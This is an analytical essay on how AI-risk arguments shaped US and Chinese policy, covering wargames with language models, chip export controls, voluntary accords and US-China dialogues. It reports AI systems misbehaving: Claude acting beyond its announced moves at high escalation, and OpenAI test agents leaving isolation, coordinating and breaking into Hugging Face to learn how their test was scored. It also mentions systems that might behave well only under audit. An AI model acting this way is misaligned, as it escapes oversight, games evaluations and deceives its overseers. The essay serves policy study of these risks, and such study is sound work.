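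Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because its training rewarded answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. This would have made the model slower to escalate without ruling escalation out. He can't check this without access to OpenAI's training data. If he is right, developers who test a model only without time pressure could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Payne, a strategist, took an interest in how models learn their habits and offered advice that AI safety researchers could act on, which makes this a good example of the third grade of engagement.

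Payne found that at low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Above an escalation score of 200, most of its actions went further than it had announced. This shows that a model can build trust and then exploit it, which worries AI safety researchers. But Payne's rules allowed bluffing, and a model that bluffs an opponent in a game may not deceive the people it works for.

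### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's most alarming results depend partly on his game's rules. The side that chose the higher-scoring step generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but no victory condition took civilian deaths into account. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn.

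No model conceded in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. It is less puzzling given that a player who concedes in this game usually loses ground, and human players under the same rules might not have conceded much either.

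Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but he seems to count every score of 450 or above as use. The threats at 850 and 950 are higher on the ladder than first use, so a model that went straight from an alert to a threat would count as having used a weapon. Claude explained one choice of the 850 option as "staying below actual nuclear use". The true figure is therefore probably lower, though the models clearly used nuclear weapons often.

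All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were simulated accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. It raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 in one game and 725 in another to 1,000, the value for all-out nuclear war.

The results also support theories of international relations less than Payne suggests. Some scenarios tested power transition theory, which predicts that rising and declining states will act before an opportunity closes. He found this reasoning in all of those games, but the scenario text included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Payne also concludes that rivals who believe each other's threats may escalate faster. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the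 fourth turn. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides found each other just as credible, but the game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These two games are too few to settle whether credibility speeds up escalation.

Payne has firmer evidence that the models have distinct styles. In an earlier study, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros recorded almost 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An older version of Gemini was ruthless in those games too, OpenAI's models were too cooperative, and Claude was flexible. A pattern that appears in two such different games is unlikely to come entirely from the rules of either one.

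These results do not predict what a government would do. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and says that researchers need to compare simulations with human reasoning before relying on them. He compared his models with theory and history, but no people played his game. Lamparth's study included people, who were less aggressive than the models.

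### Whether the players changed their minds

No one seems to have published a comparison of players' views before and after any of these exercises. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think the game works, but they judge it from their own experience. RAND's notetakers record what players say during the discussion. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players wanted a different response once they blamed an AI system for the attack, but that doesn't mean they finished the exercise thinking such an attack was more likely.

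RAND could fairly easily test whether its exercises change players' views, since it runs the same short scenarios with many groups. It could borrow a question from the Institute for Security and Technology's survey and ask players how likely AI is to escape human control within ten years, before the exercise, just after it and six months later. People who had accepted an invitation but not yet played would make a good comparison group, because they are likely to be as interested in AI as the players.

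RAND could also vary one fact in the Two Moonshots scenario. Intelligence analysts would tell half the groups that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage for years, and the other half that rivals would catch up within months. If the two halves gave the president different advice, that would be much better evidence that beliefs about the race drive policy.

To interpret a change in the players' estimates, RAND would also have to ask for their reasons, because two hours spent fighting a simulated rogue AI can make the danger feel more likely without providing any new evidence for it.

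## Which scenarios governments have acted on

Real policies are better evidence than wargames of which dangers a government takes seriously, because they require money and can lose a government votes and diplomatic goodwill. Players in a wargame can recommend anything without those consequences. But policies are poor evidence of why a government takes a danger seriously, because officials seldom record whose ideas persuaded them. Even a policy adopted six months after a famous essay may not have been influenced by it.

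### Four scenarios and the official response

| Scenario | Main promoters | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| A rival reaches AGI first | AI companies, China specialists, some AI safety researchers | Restricted chip exports from 2022; made winning the race the goal of its 2025 AI Action Plan |
| AI enters nuclear command | Nuclear strategists, arms-control specialists | Agreed with China in 2024 to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions |
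| People misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks | Biosecurity and cyber specialists, AI safety researchers | Began testing models; backed screening of DNA orders under both Biden and Trump |
| AI escapes control | AI safety researchers, later some company heads | Obtained voluntary promises from companies |

Fear of a Chinese lead, which both parties share, has produced the most costly of these policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Neither remark mentions AGI. A senator who thinks of AI as an industry like steel or cars could make either one, so support for beating China doesn't show that Congress believed in the AGI scenario.

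Strategists worried about computers in nuclear command long before AGI became a political subject. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) describes Joe Biden's talks with Xi Jinping as perhaps the most significant part of Biden's AI diplomacy. The talks led to an agreement that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch missiles. Even under the agreement, software that interprets radar warnings could mislead a president who makes the final decision.

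The Biden and Trump administrations differed least on the misuse scenario. Within days of taking office, Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety. But his AI Action Plan repeated Biden's proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stop customers from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The government institutes that test AI models also continued under new names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

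Loss of control briefly received official attention in 2023. ChatGPT had just drawn wide public attention to AI, a prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and the head of OpenAI warned of human extinction. The G7 countries then agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that covered, among much else, tests of whether AI models could copy themselves. Kraus notes that the G7 leaders' statement on AI two years later did not contain the word "safety".

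The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in an order on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes the order. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend. Hegseth at least recognised the conflict between speed and control, which most politicians ignore when they talk about the race. Whether he was right depends on the size of the two risks, and the quoted passage gives no estimate of either.

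### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, traces them partly to the AI safety community. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he claims that people who worked on AI alignment first popularised the idea that computing power, or "compute", is a strategic chokepoint. If he is right, AI researchers helped shape a major foreign-policy decision.

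Triolo's evidence from their writings is thin. He says that Nick Bostrom, in a paper on openness in AI development, "indirectly seeded" some of the ideas. But in the passage Triolo quotes in a footnote, Bostrom thinks a company or small group is more likely to gain a large advantage from a breakthrough in algorithms than from controlling most of the world's computing power. Triolo's other example is better, a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI in which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark discussed computing power four years before the controls.

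*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest treatment, but it appeared sixteen months after the first rules of October 2022, too late to have influenced them. Brundage and Avin were among its 19 authors, so the interest in chips does continue from the earlier report to this one, though it is hard to show that officials were reading either.

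The people who worked on the controls are a more convincing link. According to a WIRED report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Helen Toner's think tank, did the key work. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The others named are Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, and Ben Buchanan. CSET's funders included the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy.

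But these officials also belonged to the foreign-policy establishment. Buchanan's earlier book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied Jervis's security dilemma to hacking. Their careers show that both sets of ideas were present in the White House, but not which one led to the controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a more traditional explanation. In the summer of 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the original aim was "don't provide your deep competitor an input for its national security advantage". He compared advanced chips with jet engines and hypersonic missiles, which the United States would not give a rival. He thought Washington could not sell chips for civilian use and also keep them from China's military, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to it.

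Sullivan has a reason to describe the policy as narrow and defensive, since China calls it containment, but other evidence supports him. Triolo himself says that officials justified the controls mainly by citing supercomputers that could model weapons and Chinese companies' links to the military. He also names a second source for the policy, the enthusiasm for chokepoints among Washington's China specialists. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The United States had also withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union for decades without input from AI researchers.

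AGI seems to have mattered more to later policy. ChatGPT appeared a month after the first controls, and according to Transformer, the administration's concern about AGI grew in the period that followed. Sullivan says that large language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", where "the yard" is the small set of technologies the government wanted to protect. The Wire China article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cites news reports that the hope of leading in AGI partly motivated the chip controls and a later rule limiting chip exports worldwide.

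Some of those reports are ambiguous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats an Axios account in which Biden's officials privately said they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The officials were anonymous, they spoke in the administration's last weeks, and the quoted words don't mention AGI.

AI safety researchers probably helped draw attention to chips, and people with ties to them helped write the rules, but the evidence does not show that fear of AGI caused the first controls. Memos from 2021 and 2022 could settle this if they became public, particularly if they showed what officials expected China to do with the chips.

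The government also adopted only part of the researchers' idea. Limits on computing power could slow any developer that takes too many risks, including an American one, but these controls applied only to foreign buyers. According to Triolo, the focus shifted in 2021 and 2022, when people who had worried about misuse of AI in general began to concentrate on China. He thinks the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and made agreement on safety harder. The policy is at the second grade of engagement because the government adopted the researchers' method without the reason many of them had for supporting it.

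The Trump administration's decisions suggest that beliefs about AGI affect how strict the controls are. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By that summer it had decided to allow the sales, and Sullivan complained that this contradicted its promise to deny China advanced chips. It later announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, as the analyst Chris McGuire described at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, David Sacks, preferred to have Chinese AI running on American chips. Refusing to sell chips to China makes less sense if there is no AGI race to win. But Nvidia also wanted the sales, so commercial pressure favoured the same decision as scepticism about AGI.

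Support for the controls grew again in November 2026, for a different reason. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties pushed for stricter rules after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The scandal raised fair questions about how well the government enforced its rules, but Congress learned nothing new from it about what China could do with advanced AI.

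### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The best-known official recommendation about AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wanted Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition of AGI is extremely demanding and close to what most researchers call superintelligence. The word "acquiring" implies that a government could own and use such a system like a bomb.

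Justifying the programme required evidence that China was trying to build AGI, that a state programme would build it sooner than American companies, and that someone could control the result. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters when the recommendation came out that China was racing towards AGI. He also argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, but it supports Jeffrey Ding's case for spreading a technology at least as well as it supports a crash programme to invent one.

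The commission's claim about China was doubtful. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke gathered evidence against it, and Transformer adds that the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project would require. Chinese leaders could have hidden such a project, but the commission would then have needed intelligence to show that it existed.

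The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the recommendation. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The commission may have got the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which had appeared about five months earlier and used similar vocabulary. But the subject was popular in Washington that year, so the timing and vocabulary are not enough to show influence. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, but this documented connection to the industry doesn't show that Palantir shaped the text. The commission's drafts and hearing records would be better evidence,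 especially any record of whether a witness had explained how a developer might lose control of AGI.

The recommendation had little visible effect on policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised private companies fewer regulations and faster construction instead of creating a government AGI programme. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Trump did speed up permits for data centres, as Helberg had suggested to Reuters, but AI companies also wanted this. Rendall and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the United States and China had not yet imposed secrecy and technology controls as strict as those of the nuclear arms race.

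The clearest response came from critics such as Hendrycks and colleagues and Katzke and Futerman.

### The break-in and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They caused far less harm than the disasters AI safety researchers describe, but many systems had acted together outside their limits without being told to.

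In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower AI development. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei also set a limit on the slowdown, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

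His opponents used the same concern to reject any slowdown. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Democrats had asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess and pass safeguards, and that he said rushing regulations into law would lose the race to China. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

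Cruz's remark makes sense only if the robots obey the country that built them. An American system that nobody can control could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Johnson's reply is stronger, because a Chinese developer could also lose control while American companies waited. To judge Johnson's reply, Congress would need to know how much a given law would slow American companies, how quickly China would catch up, and how much safer the delay would make everyone.

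Qian, who studies Chinese AI at a British research institute, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the anxiety is partly psychological, because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and assume that a few striking successes are typical. Her conversations aren't a survey, but they show a weakness in the argument that China will catch up if the US slows down. If no lead is ever large enough, people can use that argument to reject any proposal to slow down, however dangerous the technology becomes.

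### Whether argument or events came first

The basic arguments about loss of control hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but official attention rose, fell and rose again, so something else must explain much of the change. Sullivan offered a possible explanation a year before the break-in. Demonstrations of AI had impressed him, but he said that Congress usually acts only after a real-world event, citing the Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

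The autumn of 2026 mostly fits his prediction. At a panel on 11 September, recorded in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026), the moderator said that members of Congress were drafting bills quickly, sometimes in response to headlines. One of the headlines he read out was about a Republican senator questioning OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

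But Senator Sanders had acted before the attack. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reported in May that he had hosted a panel on the "existential threat" from AI with two Chinese scholars. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill on the safety of advanced AI that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. Arguments about the dangers of AI had therefore reached some members of Congress before July.

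Argument also shaped what they proposed. The political scientist John Kingdon described how new policies become possible, often after a crisis, when three streams come together: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have prepared, and the political mood. The attack drew attention to the problem, but the solutions were already available. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations as the House bill. Without years of writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, Congress might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure.

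The attack was also only one of several alarming events. The headlines at the September panel included Iran's use of Anthropic's AI against American warships and warnings of extinction from employees of AI companies. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the result is hard to interpret because the poll combined the two. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, though many of those voters may have cared more about electricity and water than about superintelligence.

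Even after these events, the government relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies in September, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they agreed on in December. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording fits what happened at Hugging Face much better than a superintelligence seizing power, which is good evidence that the events influenced the agreement, though the evidence would be stronger if the negotiators had said so.

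The proposed ban on superintelligence was still in committee when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) appeared in December. AP expected the new Democratic majority to struggle, partly because Trump resists anything that could hold back the industry.

### Company lobbying

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that technology companies, investors and their funders act as power brokers between AI and government, asking for contracts and also helping to decide which account of China officials hear. One of the paper's co-authors wrote Transformer's article, which summarises much of the paper's evidence.

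The lobbying is well documented. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. The AI Now Institute calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it ties their commercial goals to national security.

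The effect of these efforts is harder to show. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, but he heard from many opponents and gave his own reasons. Transformer describes close ties between Trump's advisers and technology investors, but presidents also choose advisers who already agree with them. Anthropic wanted stricter chip controls while Nvidia wanted weaker ones, and each did better under the administration whose views were closer to its own.

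Transformer also has an interest in the subject, which the article discloses. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the article names among the organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) uses Kingdon's theory to explain why technology companies might have unusual influence. A typical lobbyist pushes one solution, but these companies can take part at every stage of policymaking and in many policy areas at once. According to the National University of Singapore, where Taeihagh works, they can influence both how people see a problem and which solutions look practical. AI companies have this advantage because they run the tests that reveal many of the dangers and employ many of the people who can explain them.

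September 2026 was an unusually good test of AI companies' influence, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for restraint. The government agreed to audits instead of slowing development. The companies seem to have had much more influence when they asked for things the president already wanted.

### Party politics, institutions and familiar threats

Party politics explains the fall in attention to safety better than concern about China does. Kraus writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term has sometimes covered misinformation and diversity as well as catastrophes. A researcher worried about extinction could be ignored because of a dispute about biased chatbots. But France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in 2023, before Trump's return, because it had a promising AI company, Mistral, to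 protect.

Trump has borrowed the word "superintelligence", which many AI researchers use as a warning. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that he ordered the executive branch to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official communications, partly to improve the technology's image. In October he also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). If officials apply the word to every chatbot, they will find it harder to discuss a law against the system those researchers fear.

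Existing institutions made the other scenarios easier to act on. The Commerce Department already licensed exports, diplomats negotiated about nuclear weapons, and biosecurity specialists knew which DNA sequences to look for. No department was responsible for stopping an AI system that resisted its owners, which is one reason Sanders and Casar proposed to create such a department.

In his interview, Sullivan said he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and had called people to ask how accurate it was. He took existential risk seriously but found it "too imponderable at the moment", and felt better prepared to deal with cyberattacks and lost jobs. He hoped that solving those problems would prepare the government for the larger one. That might work for AI agents that break into computers, since better network security would help against them too, but it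 would help much less with giving a very capable system the right goals.

The accord of 2026 takes the same approach. Governments and companies already use auditors, board committees and internal controls to prevent financial fraud. Auditors can check whether an AI system has entered a network without permission, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a system was behaving well only because it expected an audit.

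## Institutions and dialogues that try to connect the two sides

Officials used auditors and export licences partly because they already knew how to use them. Since about 2018, donors worried about AI have funded research centres, fellowships and papers that could give officials other ideas. Meanwhile, scientists, retired officials and diplomats have tried to start a similar exchange of ideas between Washington and Beijing.

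### Research centres that hire from both fields

Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, an unusually large grant for a new think tank. CSET employs data scientists and specialists on China and national security. It translates Chinese policy documents so that analysts who don't read Chinese can check what others claim about them. A congressional aide with a week to prepare for a hearing can call CSET's staff for help with subjects that take longer to learn, such as how chips are made and how Chinese ministries work.

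CSET's most visible effect has come through people who moved into government. Jason Matheny, its first director, went to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND the next year. Several officials who worked on the 2022 chip controls had ties to CSET.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains newcomers. Allan Dafoe built it at Oxford, inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became independent in 2021. Its fellows come from law, economics, political science and computer science, and spend about three months on a supervised research project. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI plans at GovAI years before he published his book on diffusion, so one of the strongest arguments against an AGI race came from someone the AI safety community had helped train.

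The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brings political scientists and technical researchers together on the same projects. Its director, Robert Trager, helped write two of the race models that added political conditions to the AI researchers' original. That work shows an advantage of a joint centre over a reading list, because someone who understands both literatures can find the assumption a result depends on and change it.

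RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative mostly brings in people with established careers and runs crisis exercises for them. RAND and Perry World House also commissioned the five papers on AGI and international security from Fearon, Kreps and others. A commission is an inexpensive way to get a leading scholar to work on AGI for a few months, but the scholar can then return to other subjects.

A few people connect these organisations. Matheny, for example, came from Bostrom's institute, and Dafoe wrote one of the race models with Trager. People who already trust each other can pass ideas on quickly. But their influence on government depends on who holds office, and much of CSET's network left the White House with Biden in January 2025.

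### Fellows inside government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Its founding director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. Horizon trains the fellows and pays for their placements, and the host office decides what they work on. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has similarly sent scientists to Congress since 1973, because members often vote on technical subjects that nobody on their staff has studied.

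Unlike a published paper, a fellow can respond while an office is drafting a bill, for example by pointing out that a definition would cover the wrong systems or that a proposed test is impossible. She also learns why sensible ideas fail, perhaps because two committees both claim authority over the subject. If she later returns to AI research, she takes that knowledge with her, so placements could carry ideas in both directions. Horizon's results are hard to measure, though, because an adviser's work usually appears under someone else's name.

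### What the donors' money changes

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working in offices that helped shape AI policy. Critics in his article feared that donors worried about human extinction were steering Congress away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also thought that licences for the most powerful models would protect the companies that had already built them. Two months later he reported that RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

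RAND lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn among the donors to its AGI initiative. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so the donors have some financial interests as well as philosophical ones.

Horizon replied that it doesn't select fellows for their opinions about AI risk or tell them what to recommend. RAND says that its donors have no influence over its findings. The published work gives these replies some support, since grant recipients have not all reached the same alarming conclusion. RAND's initiative paid for an essay in which Fearon denies that AGI would end nuclear deterrence, and Helen Toner of CSET is among the better-known critics of the race metaphor.

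But donors can shape research without changing any findings, because they help decide which questions get studied. RAND's robot-insurgency exercise may be an example. The two American surveys of spring 2026 may be another. The Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, asked national-security specialists how likely AI was to escape human control, while the Council on Foreign Relations asked its members nothing about AGI. The organisations differ in many other ways, so funding may not explain the contrast. Still, the errors in the first survey's publicity made respondents sound more worried than they were, which would have suited its sponsor.

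Institutions that connect two fields are meant to bring priorities from one to the other. If loss of control is a serious danger that officials have overlooked, someone has to pay to bring it to their attention, and no department exists to do that. Criticism of importing priorities is stronger if ideas move in only one direction. Donors have spent a great deal on teaching the foreign-policy establishment about AI, but their spending on teaching AI researchers why states distrust each other has been much less visible.

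### Scientists in one room, strategists in another

In diplomacy, "track II" means talks between unofficial experts from rival states, often with their governments' knowledge. Participants can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, then tell officials at home how the other side reacted.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began such a dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Its early leading figures were John Allen, a retired general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser on technology, has taken part in a track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded beside a United Nations conference, he described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as shared concerns for the United States and China.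 Those are mainly dangers of misuse, which security specialists have studied for decades.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety started in October 2023. Most participants were scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to create authorities that could detect severe AI incidents and to prepare a joint plan for responding to them.

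The talks between the United States and China are therefore also divided between AI researchers and foreign-policy experts. An American computer scientist may find it easier to discuss self-improving AI with a Chinese computer scientist than with an American deterrence expert. The scientists can agree on a red line without settling how one government would find out that the other had crossed it, or what it would do next. The strategists could help with those questions because they know a great deal about inspections and crises, but they need technical colleagues to tell them which changes in a model are dangerous.

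### How the official talks developed

| Date | Place | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | San Francisco | Agreed to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Met to discuss AI risks and global governance |
| November 2024 | Lima | Agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreed to start new talks |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Held a dialogue under their trade talks, then agreed on a channel for reporting incidents |
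| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Discussed human control and "guardrails" at a summit |

Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials with ties to CSET, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. The meeting had no immediate result, but the two presidents endorsed human control of nuclear decisions six months later.

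The talks then lapsed for about a year and a half. Trump and Xi agreed to revive them in May 2026 in response to growing concern about AI in Washington and Beijing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, links this concern to Anthropic's release that April of Mythos, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Trade officials took charge this time. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the September dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry calling it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. (It was not their first on AI, because Geneva had come more than two years earlier.)

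Bessent and He already had a working relationship and could reach their presidents, which scientists usually cannot. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and they may start to treat safety as another concession. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026) that the two countries had to manage such disputes to stop relations getting worse. If Beijing made its help with safety depend on access to chips, Washington would have to choose between chip controls and cooperation on safety, both of which it defends as necessary for security.

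The *Global Times* had made a related complaint in September about Amodei's plan to slow development while tightening limits on China's chips. A Chinese critic could accept that AI was dangerous and still see the plan as protection for an American monopoly. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, took a similar position in November, calling for more dialogue and cooperation on AI but opposing turning technology into a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

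Wang was speaking to Americans who had come to Beijing for the fifteenth round of a dialogue between the two countries' political parties. VOV lists party representatives, strategists and business people on the American side, and officials, universities, research institutes and civic groups on the Chinese side. Some of the academics may have known a lot about AI, but nobody had brought them together for that reason.

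### Why each government wants to talk

Some American arguments for dialogue could make it less useful. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event that talking helped Washington see where China was succeeding and failing in AI. Chow reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

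Chu's argument should appeal to an American senator who thinks talks are a favour to China, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it good reason to say nothing of interest. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with arms inspections. Each government could limit the damage by first sharing information that helps both sides equally, such as how an agent escaped its test environment. Details of a network the agent could have attacked would be much more sensitive.

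Both governments also tend to find the danger in the other country's technology. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television, took its examples from the United States. In one, which CNN had reported, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. The military had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered, just in time, that AI had helped write the report. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

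Both complaints may be justified. But a government that thinks only the other side's AI is dangerous will want the other side to stop but will see no reason to slow down itself. The AI safety community's argument is harder for a patriotic official to accept, because it applies to systems his own country's companies have built.

### What an incident channel would need

The most practical outcome of the September summit was an agreement to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements differed slightly. The American text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "SI", for Trump's preferred "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026".

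Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood the channel was already running. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers by then, but a working system would require more than that.

Paul Triolo, the critic of chip controls, explained some of the requirements to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the channel, perhaps at the institutes that already test AI models. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate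 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

The governments would have heard about the attack on Hugging Face under Triolo's threshold but might not have under Chan's, since the agents did no comparable damage. AI safety researchers would still consider the case extremely informative. A low threshold would produce many more calls, including some that officials would come to ignore.

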